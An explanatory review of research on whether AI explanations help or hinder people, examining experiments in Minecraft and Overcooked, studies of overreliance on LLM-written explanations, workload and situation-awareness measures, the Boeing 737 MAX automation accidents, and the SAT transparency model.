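# When AI explanations make skilled people perform worse

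## What an explanation gives its reader and what it costs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who work with them. An explanation is anything an AI system shows about how or why it reached an output or chose an action, beyond the output itself. It may be a set of highlighted words in a text that a program has classified, a diagram of a robot's decision rules or, more recently, a paragraph written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Much of the field has expected that people who understand a machine better will work better with it. Experiments have supported this for some people and some tasks. In other experiments, explanations slowed people down or made them more likely to accept a machine's mistakes, and in at least one, the skilled people were the ones who did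 worse.

That experiment took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked each player to build a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. A software partner could fetch materials and craft some of the parts, but it could not build. The player had the game in one window and the partner's view in another. In some rounds, a panel underneath showed either a short phrase describing what the partner was doing or a diagram of the rules by which it chose its actions, with the active branch highlighted. A player who knows the game well might have a wall half built and need stairs. If the partner is about to craft them, she should carry on with the wall, but if it is about to fetch stone, she should make them herself. She can find out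 which from the panel, but she places no blocks while she reads it.

The panel can give her a better mental model, a working idea of how the AI behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do and when it will fail. She can then plan around her partner and catch its mistakes sooner, without having to keep watching it, which Paleja and colleagues call a costly and tedious process. For example, if the diagram showed that the partner checks the stock of stone but never the stock of wood, she could foresee a shortage of planks before it delayed the roof. An explanation is meant to bring much the same benefit when an AI gives advice instead of acting. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this benefit as knowing when to trust a suggestion and when to be sceptical, for instance because the reasons offered for it make no sense.

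Noticing, reading and interpreting an explanation takes time, gaze and mental effort away from the task. It also takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Eye trackers can measure part of this. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) had thirteen people steer through a simulated rescue mission, with and without an LLM that sent radio-style instructions to a chat panel. With the LLM available, people looked less at the game and more at the chat, and their pupil size varied more, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of higher mental load or arousal. They also scored more points and rescued more victims per step, though not more victims in total, so the instructions may have been worth the attention they took from the game.

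Keeping track of a machine takes attention even when there is no explanation panel to read. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew argued that pilots need active mental effort to keep their understanding of events current, and that this effort competes with the task at hand. A good panel might therefore save some of the attention that monitoring requires. Researchers have to measure whether it saves more attention than it takes, and the instruments for doing so vary in quality.

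### Measuring awareness and workload

In human factors, situation awareness means a person's grasp of what is going on around her. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found that all 14 earlier reviews they examined referred to Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening, for example that the partner is standing at the supply chest. Level 2 is understanding it, in this case that the partner is there because stone has run low. Level 3 is predicting what comes next, here that the partner will go and dig, which will delay the stairs. Awareness changes from moment to moment. To interpret what they see, people use a mental model, which is more lasting.

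The best-validated test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screen and asks the participant factual questions, such as where the partner is, what it takes into account when it chooses an action and what it will do next. Each answer is right or wrong, so the score does not depend on how well informed people feel. This is an advantage because people's ratings of their own awareness mostly do not agree with SAGAT scores and may reflect confidence and workload instead. In one analysis that Moens and colleagues cover, SAGAT detected a theoretically predicted difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended. There is much less evidence that the scores are consistent.

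Reviewers also disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work. Some call SAGAT intrusive, but 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found none. To avoid the possible disturbance, Paleja and colleagues ran two separate experiments. In one, people watched recorded stretches of play and answered SAGAT questions. In the other, people built against the clock. As a result, nobody knows how much the builders understood while they were building.

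High awareness doesn't guarantee good work either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so people can understand more and still perform no better. Moens and colleagues therefore reject inferring awareness from performance.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its displays place on working memory. Researchers often approach it through the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls the de facto method of asking people how hard a task was. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), own performance, effort and frustration. The manual from NASA sets out the procedure. The participant marks each scale on a line of 20 steps, which becomes a rating *r*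 between 0 and 100. She then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*. The overall score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Say a builder rates mental demand at 80 with a weight of 5, time pressure at 70 with a weight of 4, effort at 60 with 3, performance at 40 with 2, frustration at 30 with 1, and physical demand at 10 with 0. The weighted ratings add up to 970, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 65.

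That figure is self-reported and covers bodily effort and frustration as well as working memory. It also combines the load from the house and the panel, so the panel's share can be estimated only by comparing rounds with it and rounds without it. NASA describes the index as the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue that grades questionnaires against a checklist of good practice in scale development, gives it 38%. TLX scores are easy to compare across studies because the index is widely used, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence about cognitive load.

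### Slower, less accurate, or more easily misled

Even with completion time and accuracy, which look simpler than awareness and workload, it can be unclear what counts as doing worse. A person given an explanation may take longer, get fewer answers right, or agree more often with the AI when it is wrong (overreliance). Discussions of explainable AI often treat these as the same problem, though any one of them can occur without the others.

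Speed was the goal in the Minecraft experiment, and Paleja and colleagues measured performance by the time players took to finish the house. Skilled players did worse with explanations in the sense that they took longer. The partner gave no advice that they could wrongly follow. In a hospital, a few extra seconds might be harmless, or a sign that the doctor is checking. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists completion time among the measures used in medical studies, and one entry includes the warning that it "does not measure performance".

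Accuracy, the share of answers a person gets right, has a different weakness, which is that it can stay flat while overreliance grows. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. People who see only its answers accept 60 of the 70 right ones and reject 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so they get 75 cases right. If explanations then make all of the AI's answers more convincing, people might accept 65 of the right ones and reject only 10 of the wrong ones. They still get 75 cases right, but they now accept 20 wrong answers instead of 15. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the explanations have made the outcome worse without changing accuracy.

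Bansal and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2021, in studies with 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so accuracy changed little overall. That work predates today's LLM assistants, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for LLM-written explanations. People relied more on the AI's predictions, largely because they accepted more of the wrong ones, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. People who read the most aggressively persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond. The measured delay may understate how much attention the explanations took, because they appeared word by word and timing began only once the full text was on screen, which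 left out any earlier reading. These analyses were exploratory, and response times varied a great deal from person to person, so the evidence for slower responses is weaker than the evidence for increased reliance.

### The comparison behind the result

Whether an explanation seems to help depends heavily on what the experimenter compares it with. Comparing explained advice with the AI's advice alone isolates what the explanation adds, whereas a comparison with no AI at all also includes the effect of the advice. In one earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved even more by copying its answers without reading the explanations.

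A sound design has two baseline groups, people who have no AI and people who see only its recommendation, to compare with people who also see an explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes such a design. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that draws on more than one kind of data. Adding explanations in ordinary language to the same advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed good advice and overrode bad, by only 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Despite the small gain, the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

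When the AI acts instead of advising, the equivalent of advice alone is the same partner with the panel blank. The Minecraft experiment had this condition, but the rescue experiment did not. Oveisi and Manjunatha compared LLM guidance with no LLM, and they prompted the model to leave out its reasoning. Requesting guidance also briefly revealed the victims' health, which players otherwise could not see. Their results are good evidence that text in a side panel draws the eye away from a task, but they cannot show what an explanation would have added to that distraction.

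Researchers draw the line between advice and explanation in different places. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, counts as explanation any information that helps users understand a model, including its confidence in an answer. Bansal and colleagues included the confidence figure in their baseline and tested what explanations added. Their choice fits the narrower definition better, because a confidence figure gives no reason for the answer. It also makes a benefit from explanations harder to show, because people in the baseline already had a hint about when to doubt the AI.

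Studies define "expert" even more loosely. Paleja and colleagues admitted only people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, timed each one building the house alone, and called the faster cluster experts. These experts, like everyone else in the sample, were aged between 18 and 23. Oveisi and Manjunatha sorted people by how well they tracked moving objects and found a target among distractors, which is closer to a test of attention than of experience in rescue work. In a hospital study, an expert may be a consultant physician who has practiced for decades, is responsible for the outcome, and has seen many more cases than any experiment could show her. A result about one of these groups is at best a reason to look for the same result in another.

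Researchers offer four main accounts of how explanations affect skilled people. Advocates of transparency hold that operators should see more of a machine's goals, workings and limits. A second group regards much explanation as redundant for experts. It draws on expertise reversal, the finding from research on learning that guidance for beginners can stop helping, or even harm, people who know more. A third group argues that explanations can do harm by persuading, because a fluent reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. A fourth holds that people choose how much attention to give an explanation by weighing the effort of reading it against what they expect to gain.

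## The experiment in which explanations slowed skilled players

Paleja and colleagues presented the Minecraft experiment in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, before the LLM assistants now in everyday use existed. In the first of its two studies, explanations helped viewers of recorded play understand the partner. In the second, they slowed the skilled builders. The researchers concluded from these results that paying attention to the panel hurt experts' performance more than a better understanding of the partner helped it. That may be right, but neither study measured this tradeoff directly.

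### The partner and the panel

The partner was a hand-written program that ran on two decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final choice. Each tree was two questions deep and had four possible endings. The program used the first tree to infer what the player was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the second to choose its own next action, based on that inference and facts such as how much wood was stored. It could chop two kinds of wood, mine two kinds of stone, and craft planks, sticks, axes and pickaxes. Paleja and colleagues wrote five versions of the second tree, one for each phase of the build. After each action, the partner put its spare materials into a chest that both players could open, then began the cycle again.

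The player could not give the partner orders or send it messages, and could influence it only through her own behaviour, because its choices depended on hers. Suppose it fetched wood whenever stocks were low and she was busy crafting. A player who knew this could start crafting when she wanted more wood, so knowing the rules could help in principle. But the researchers had also run a pilot with 30 people and adjusted the program until it was highly collaborative, so even a player who didn't know the rules had a helpful partner.

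The three conditions were a blank panel, a status explanation and a decision-tree explanation. The status explanation was a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", that repeated much of what an attentive player could already see in the window showing the partner's view. The decision-tree explanation was a diagram containing information that a player could otherwise get only by watching the partner for a long time.

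The second study also varied how much of the program the panel explained. Half the players saw explanations only for the partner's own actions. The other half saw explanations for both trees, so they also learned what the partner inferred they were doing.

### What people understood when they only watched

For the first study, Paleja and colleagues recruited 48 people online, aged 18 to 58, with an average age under 22. Each person watched three recordings of about ten minutes, one for each condition, in random order. Every two minutes the recording stopped for a round of SAGAT questions, three for each level of situation awareness. At level 1, a viewer might have to say what the partner was doing or how many pieces of wood were in the chest. Level 2 had true-or-false statements about the rules, such as that the partner takes into account whether it has a pickaxe. At level 3, viewers had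 to predict the partner's next action or pick the circumstances in which it would mine cobblestone.

Explanations made no significant difference at level 1, presumably because the two views of the game already showed what was going on. Both kinds of explanation raised level 2 scores, and the diagram raised them more than the status phrase did. Only the diagram raised level 3 scores significantly above those with no explanation. The evidence is much stronger for level 2 (χ²(2) = 34.2, *p* < .001) than for level 3 (*F*(2, 94) = 4.01, *p* < .05). The *p*-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if explanations had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below .05. The level 3 effect was modest, with the type of panel accounting for about 8% of the variation in scores after consistent differences between viewers are excluded.

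These results show that people took in what the panel contained. They are weaker evidence that people gained a working understanding of the partner, because many of the level 2 questions asked about facts printed in the diagram, which a viewer who had just read it could answer from memory. The pauses also came at regular intervals, so viewers could prepare for them. Most importantly, the viewers did not have to build a house, so they could study the panel for ten minutes without neglecting another task. This makes the first study close to a best case for what these explanations can teach.

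### What happened when people had to build

The second study had 30 players, each taking part for about an hour and three-quarters. They began with a tutorial, which they had to finish within ten minutes to continue. Each player then built the house alone while the partner stood idle. This gave the players practice and let the researchers measure their skill before any explanation could influence it. Each player then built the house three more times with the partner, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told the players they would have three different partners, but the partner was the same program every time.

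Before each timed build, players watched a video of about 30 seconds showing the screen they would see. If the screen would include an explanation, they also read a tutorial on the explanation panel. The tutorial for the diagram included questions to check that they could read a decision tree. None of this counted towards the build time. It is therefore unlikely that the experts were slow simply because the diagram was new to them, though a short video and text are not much practice.

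People who were fast alone were also fast with the partner (*F*(1, 26) = 23.5, *p* < .001). The solo times formed two clusters, 17 experts and 13 novices, which the researchers analysed separately. Even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience, which everyone needed to take part.

| Comparison of build times | 13 novices | 17 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status phrase against no explanation | Faster with the phrase (*p* < .05) | Not reported |
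| Diagram against no explanation | No significant benefit | Not reported |
| Status phrase against diagram | Faster with the phrase (*p* < .05) | Not reported |
| Any explanation against none | Not reported | Slower with an explanation (*t*(33) = 2.09, *p* < .05) |
| Both trees explained against one | No significant difference | Slower with both (*F*(1, 15) = 5.27, *p* < .05) |

For novices, the type of panel made a significant difference overall (*F*(2, 22) = 4.67, *p* < .05), and only the status phrase helped. The diagram had taught viewers more in the first study but did not make novices faster, which Paleja and colleagues took as a sign of information overload. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the panel covered both trees.

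Novices and experts together rated the partner as more intelligent with the diagram than without an explanation, felt closer to it and rated it higher as a teammate. Players who saw explanations for only one tree also trusted the partner more with the diagram. The program was the same each time, so the diagram must have made the difference. A company that tested such a diagram by asking users whether they liked it would have judged it a success and missed the experts' slower times.

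### Whether attention explains the delay

Paleja and colleagues write in their abstract that the slowdown indicates that attending to the explanations hindered players more than it helped them. They present this as a hypothesis in their discussion, which is more accurate. They suggest that the partner already behaved roughly as an experienced player would expect, so the panel distracted experts without giving them much information they needed.

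The researchers did not test the builders' awareness. They labelled the conditions by the levels that viewers had reached in the first study, so the condition with the diagram represented all three levels. But a player who is busy placing blocks may look at the diagram once a minute, or never. The first study also did not report separate results for skilled players, so it is unclear whether experts learned anything from the panel even when they had time to read it. If they learned a lot but lost time doing so, a quicker way of presenting the same information might help them, but if they learned nothing, it would be better to remove the panel.

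The study also had no eye tracking, so there is no record of how long anyone looked at the panel. The closest measure of attention was the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which participants completed after each build. Workload scores did not differ significantly between conditions, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that explanations overloaded people. The scores cover the whole build, and answers to the different workload questions agreed only moderately well (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect consistency). The researchers also reported the ratings for novices and experts together, so if explanations made the work easier for novices and harder for experts, the two changes could have cancelled out.

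The researchers' best support for their hypothesis is that experts were slower when they had more to read. If reading takes time, a panel that covers two trees should slow them more than a panel that covers one, and it did. However, each player saw only one version, so the 17 experts were split between two groups, and a few slow builders in one group could have produced much of the difference. The extra information could also have slowed experts for another reason, for example by making them doubt a plan that was already good.

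### How firm the slowdown is

Whatever its cause, the slowdown is less certain than the usual summary suggests, because the researchers divided players into experts and novices after collecting the data. They used solo times from before anyone had seen an explanation, so the split could not create a difference between one player's builds with and without the panel. But splitting players afterward gives researchers an additional way to look for a significant result. It also turns a continuous measure into two categories, which puts the slowest expert and the fastest novice in different groups however close their times are. With 30 players, the researchers could have used the solo times directly and tested whether the effect of explanations changed steadily with speed.

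The result for experts also only just reached significance. With 33 degrees of freedom, *t* had to exceed about 2.03, and it was 2.09 (*p* ≈ .044). A single player could determine whether a result this close is significant. Practice could also have distorted the result, since everyone built the same house four times. The researchers randomised the order of the three conditions, but with six possible orders and only 17 people, some orders will occur more often than others by chance. If experts got more of their explanation rounds early, they would have been slower in those rounds anyway.

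Paleja and colleagues also do not give the experts' delay in seconds or minutes in the text. They plot build times relative to the rounds without explanations. A *t*-value shows how confidently one can distinguish a difference from zero, so readers cannot use it to work out whether the panel slowed an expert by ten seconds or two minutes.

A more consequential problem is that it is unclear which explanation slowed the experts down. For novices, the researchers compared all three conditions. For experts, they report only a comparison between having an explanation and not having one, and its 33 degrees of freedom suggest that it combined the status phrase with the diagram. Seventeen experts with three builds each produce 51 build times. Estimating a separate baseline for each expert and one effect of explanations uses 18 degrees of freedom, which leaves 33. Comparing only one type of explanation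 with none would have meant 17 pairs of times and 16 degrees of freedom.

The diagram may have caused most of the delay, and the status phrase little or none. Novices, too, were slower with the diagram than with the phrase. Perhaps a complicated diagram slows anyone who has to build a house at the same time, while a short phrase helps slower players and makes no difference to faster ones. If so, skilled players have less to gain from explanations, but explanations as such do not harm them.

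Researchers who claim that explanations affect experts and novices differently would normally test for an interaction, that is, whether the effects in the two groups differ by more than chance would allow. Paleja and colleagues report separate tests for the two groups but no interaction test. Paleja's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), describes both studies again with the same statistics and does not add one. Significant effects in opposite directions usually indicate an interaction, but these two results do not measure the same thing. The novices' gain came from the status phrase, while the experts' loss is an average over the phrase and the diagram.

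Despite these limitations, the study is reasonable evidence that one or both of these panels slowed fast Minecraft players who had a predictable partner. Each player was compared with themselves, which removes much of the noise, and the researchers could explain the direction of the effect. The study is much weaker evidence for a general rule that explanations make experts worse.

### Taking the explanation out of the game

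If the panel slowed experts by drawing their attention away from the game, showing the explanation between rounds should avoid the problem. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 people who played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as they can. Each person's partner was an AI trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, and its rules took the form of a decision tree. In one condition, people could look at the tree after each round for as long as they liked. In another, they played with the same partner but saw only a pause screen between rounds.

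Looking at the tree did not measurably raise scores, even though it no longer competed for attention. Understanding the partner may not have been worth much in the first place, but the comparison is weak evidence because each condition had only ten people, too few to realistically analyze skilled players separately. The trees were also tiny. After the researchers simplified them, the tree for one kitchen had two endings and the tree for the other had three, so people could learn little from them that they would not have noticed while playing.

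In follow-up work, a team that includes Paleja built a tool that lets players review a round after it ends (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*). The team also built a version of Minecraft for experiments that runs in a web browser, which should make it easier to repeat the house-building study with more people.

### A cooking game with a learned partner

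Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether explanations would help when they came from a partner that had learned its behaviour. They considered the Minecraft experiment one of the most comprehensive studies of its kind, but objected that its partner was an assistant that followed hand-written rules, unlike most systems in current research, and could not do the player's job. Their own experiment used Overcooked, where both cooks can do every task.

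Their partner also worked on two levels. One part chose a subtask from a list of twelve, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and another carried out the movements. The explanations were status explanations, short sentences like "Now I'll" followed by the subtask the partner was about to do. The system gave them only when they seemed useful for coordination, because people in a pilot had found a constant stream overwhelming. Fourteen participants played without explanations, fourteen saw them as text at the bottom of the screen and ten heard them from a synthetic voice. Everyone played four 80-second rounds in the same kitchen.

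People without explanations scored 125 points on average, and people with them scored 114. The difference is about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = -0.51), large enough to matter if real, but it was not significant (*p* = .136). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better, so the data are compatible with both a serious loss and a slight gain.

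The study was too small to settle the matter. Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.86 standard deviations, and they describe their work as exploratory. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, they would have needed a little over 60 people in each of two groups, but they had 38 in total. The lower scores are consistent with the experts' slowdown in Minecraft, as they point out, but two uncertain results in the same direction provide only modest support.

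The explanations are harder to blame for the lower scores because several people in the text group said they had not noticed the messages until the later rounds. One of them realised only in the last round that the partner was communicating, and that was also their highest-scoring round. Unread messages cannot take much attention away from the game, yet the text group had the lowest average of all, at 113 points, compared with 116 for the group that heard the voice. If unnoticed text appears to lower scores as much as speech that everyone noticed, some of the gap probably comes from which people happened to be in which group.

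### Faster learning or a slower start

Fernandes and Sardinha put more emphasis on how quickly people improved, and suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the partner even if they do not help right away. Scores rose by an average of 9.3 points per round with explanations and 4.6 without. This difference was not significant either (*p* = .087), and the evidence was weaker when they compared the three groups separately (*p* = .151).

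Even if the difference in improvement is real, it does not show that people with explanations learned more. A steep line can mean that someone ended high or that they started low. The published averages make it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened, assuming that the scores of 125 and 114 are averages over all four rounds. The middle of four rounds lies one and a half rounds after the first, so the fitted score in the first round is the average minus one and a half times the improvement per round:

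- without explanations: 125 − 1.5 × 4.6 ≈ 118 in the first round, rising to about 132 in the fourth
- with explanations: 114 − 1.5 × 9.3 ≈ 100 in the first round, rising to about 128 in the fourth

On these figures, the group with explanations started about 18 points behind the group without them and finished about 4 points behind. People who heard the explanations did slightly better than those who read them, and finished about level with the group that had none.

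This result can be read in three ways. Explanations may have been a burden at first, until people got used to them or stopped listening. They may also have taught people something useful about the partner that would have put them ahead with more practice. If both trends had continued, the group with explanations would have overtaken the other in a fifth round, but nobody played one, and scores in a game like this tend to level off as people approach the best strategy. Finally, the groups may have differed from the beginning. They were similar in age, gender and experience with video games, but neither played a scored round without explanations first, so there is no way to check whether they were equally good at this game. A group that starts badly by chance will usually improve faster, because it has more room to improve.

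The Minecraft study had a better design in this respect, since everyone built the house alone first and then played in all three conditions. But players spent only one round with each kind of panel. If explanations slow people down at first and help them later, the study would have measured only the slowdown.

### Workload and trust in a partner that changes its mind

Participants in the Overcooked study filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, after every round. Fernandes and Sardinha report no significant differences in cognitive load between the conditions, and argue from this that explanations interfered with the flow of play without making it more demanding. But the workload figures they give compare only text with speech. Mental demand was almost identical in those two groups, at 3.1 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Effort was somewhat higher with text, at 3.7 compared with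 3.2, but that difference could easily be chance. The published comparison leaves out the ratings from participants who had no explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made play more demanding.

The study's only clear result was that people who heard the explanations felt less bonded to their partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the bond at 3.2, compared with 4.3 for people who read the explanations and 4.7 for those who had none. This difference held up after a correction for the large number of scales in the questionnaire (*p* = .003). In Minecraft, explanations had the opposite effect and made people feel closer to the partner.

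Fernandes and Sardinha think the reason lies in how the AI partner made decisions. It had no fixed plan and chose a new subtask at every moment based on the current situation, so it could announce that it was going to fetch a dish and then do something else a second later. One participant who read the text noticed that this kept happening and began to watch what the partner did instead. Such mismatches were harder to miss when the announcements were spoken. This account is plausible, but the voice group had only ten people, and the voice came from whatever speech software their browser used, so some of them may just have disliked how it sounded.

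If the account is right, a drop in Overcooked scores could come from unreliable announcements, and would not be evidence that accurate ones are harmful. An explanation that is often out of date takes up attention, gives little useful information, and may lead a player to plan around something that never happens. In Minecraft, by contrast, the panel showed the rules the partner was actually following.

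The Overcooked study cannot show whether skill makes a difference, because it had no group of beginners. Its participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 84% of them played at least once a week. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore describe them as gaming experts, although familiarity with video games is not the same as skill at Overcooked. They suggest that experienced players may have found the best strategy quickly and no longer needed the explanations. Beginners might have scored higher with explanations, as the slower players in Minecraft did with the status phrase. They might equally have lost the same 11 points, in which case expertise would not explain the loss.

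## The view that operators should see more of how the machine works

Advocates of transparency can accept that the Minecraft panel slowed skilled players and still want panels like it in cockpits and control rooms. The partner in that game helped even players who ignored the panel. People who supervise machines in dangerous work have a different problem. The more reliable the machine is, the less likely they are to notice critical information and intervene effectively when it fails. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes this as the automation conundrum.

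When the machine fails, the operator has to work out what it is doing when she has the least time. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden rise in workload when operators cannot understand automation during an unexpected event. If that is right, an explanation might be a small nuisance on hundreds of ordinary days and help enough on one bad day to make up for it. An experiment in which the machine never fails would then measure the nuisance and miss most of the benefit.

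### Automation hidden from the crews of the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known example of this danger is the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines them for lessons for the nuclear industry. Boeing had put larger engines on a 1960s airframe, and they fitted only further forward and higher on the wing. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply at takeoff and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight, MCAS moved the tail stabilisers to push the nose down, without informing the pilots.

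On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor activated the MCAS software when it wasn't needed, and MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots could have countered it by trimming the stabiliser by hand, but neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned MCAS. They ended up fighting a system they could not understand, and more than 340 people died.

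Boeing had deliberately kept MCAS hidden. Its designers considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later merged it with another system's failure indicator. Emails show a request to remove MCAS from the manual, and according to the minutes of a Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact".

The accidents are strong evidence that hiding a system that can take control of an aircraft is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence for explanation panels. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the Lion Air accident. A page in the manual, some training and a warning light could have informed that first crew while taking little of their attention on a normal flight. The Ethiopian Airlines accident came after the disclosure, so knowing that such a system exists may not be enough to control it when it fails. Skraaning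 and colleagues also mention sensor maintenance and a cockpit interface that overloaded the crews, and they speculate that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors. People study this case because it ended in disaster, and it provides no evidence about flights on which one more display would have distracted a crew. Still, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later journal article on the case, points out that the research literature has lacked reports from real operations.

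### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

Part of the disagreement about transparency arises because engineers use the word in two opposite senses. In human factors research, a transparent machine is one whose goals, workings, performance and limits are visible to its operators. In remote operation and network design, the word describes a machine that people hardly notice while they work on the task. For example, someone steering a distant robot through a fast, well-designed link may feel as if she is handling the objects directly. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues propose the older term "apparency" for the first sense.

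Boeing intended MCAS to work without pilots noticing it, and assumed that it would never fail in a way that required them to step in. The same approach works well in cars, where electronic stability control corrects a loss of grip without telling the driver why. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to show drivers how it works, and they warn that showing everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators. They do not offer a general rule for which machines should show their workings, and say that designers should test the choice with people in realistic conditions.

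AI complicates the choice because many systems are hard to understand even when no one wants to hide how they work. Skraaning and colleagues therefore suggest an intermediate option, "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale for what an opaque system does without deeply understanding how it works. Most explanations of modern AI offer this at best. In the 737 MAX, by contrast, engineers knew exactly how MCAS worked and could have described it to pilots in full.

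### The three levels of the SAT model

For designers who want operators to see into a machine, the most influential guide is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people working with robots and other software agents. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but their levels describe what the display shows, while Endsley's describe what the person knows. One of their examples is a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers:

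- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the robot, this could be a battery indicator and the point on the map that it is heading for.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints that the agent takes into account. A clock icon could show that the robot is currently giving priority to saving time.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain it is. A red box next to the clock could show that the robot expects to lose time.

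Most of level 1 is the agent's output, so explanations in the sense used here begin mainly at level 2. Designers do not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* later extended the model to two-way communication between person and agent.

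The levels are meant to help people trust the agent when it is right and override it when it is wrong, so more transparency should sometimes reduce trust. If a display shows that a robot's sensors work badly in fog, its operator should rely on the robot less on a foggy day. By the model's standard, a display that only made people agree with the agent more often would fail, because success requires more correct rejections as well as more correct acceptances.

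Chen and colleagues originally expected workload to rise with the amount of information shown, because operators would have more to read and process. Designers could offset part of the increase by having the agent calculate the likely outcomes and by combining information in a single graphic. After several experiments, however, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) concluded from people's own workload ratings that the benefits of transparency need not come with a higher workload (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*).

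### Giving reasons for a drone plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the experiment that best supports this claim. Participants acted as operators sending unmanned land, air and sea vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each block at a different level of transparency. In three of the eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

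At the lowest level, people saw only the basic plans. At the middle level, they also saw the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much factors such as speed and coverage mattered. The highest level added information about uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. Since the lowest level was close to advice alone, the experiment nearly isolates the effect of adding an explanation.

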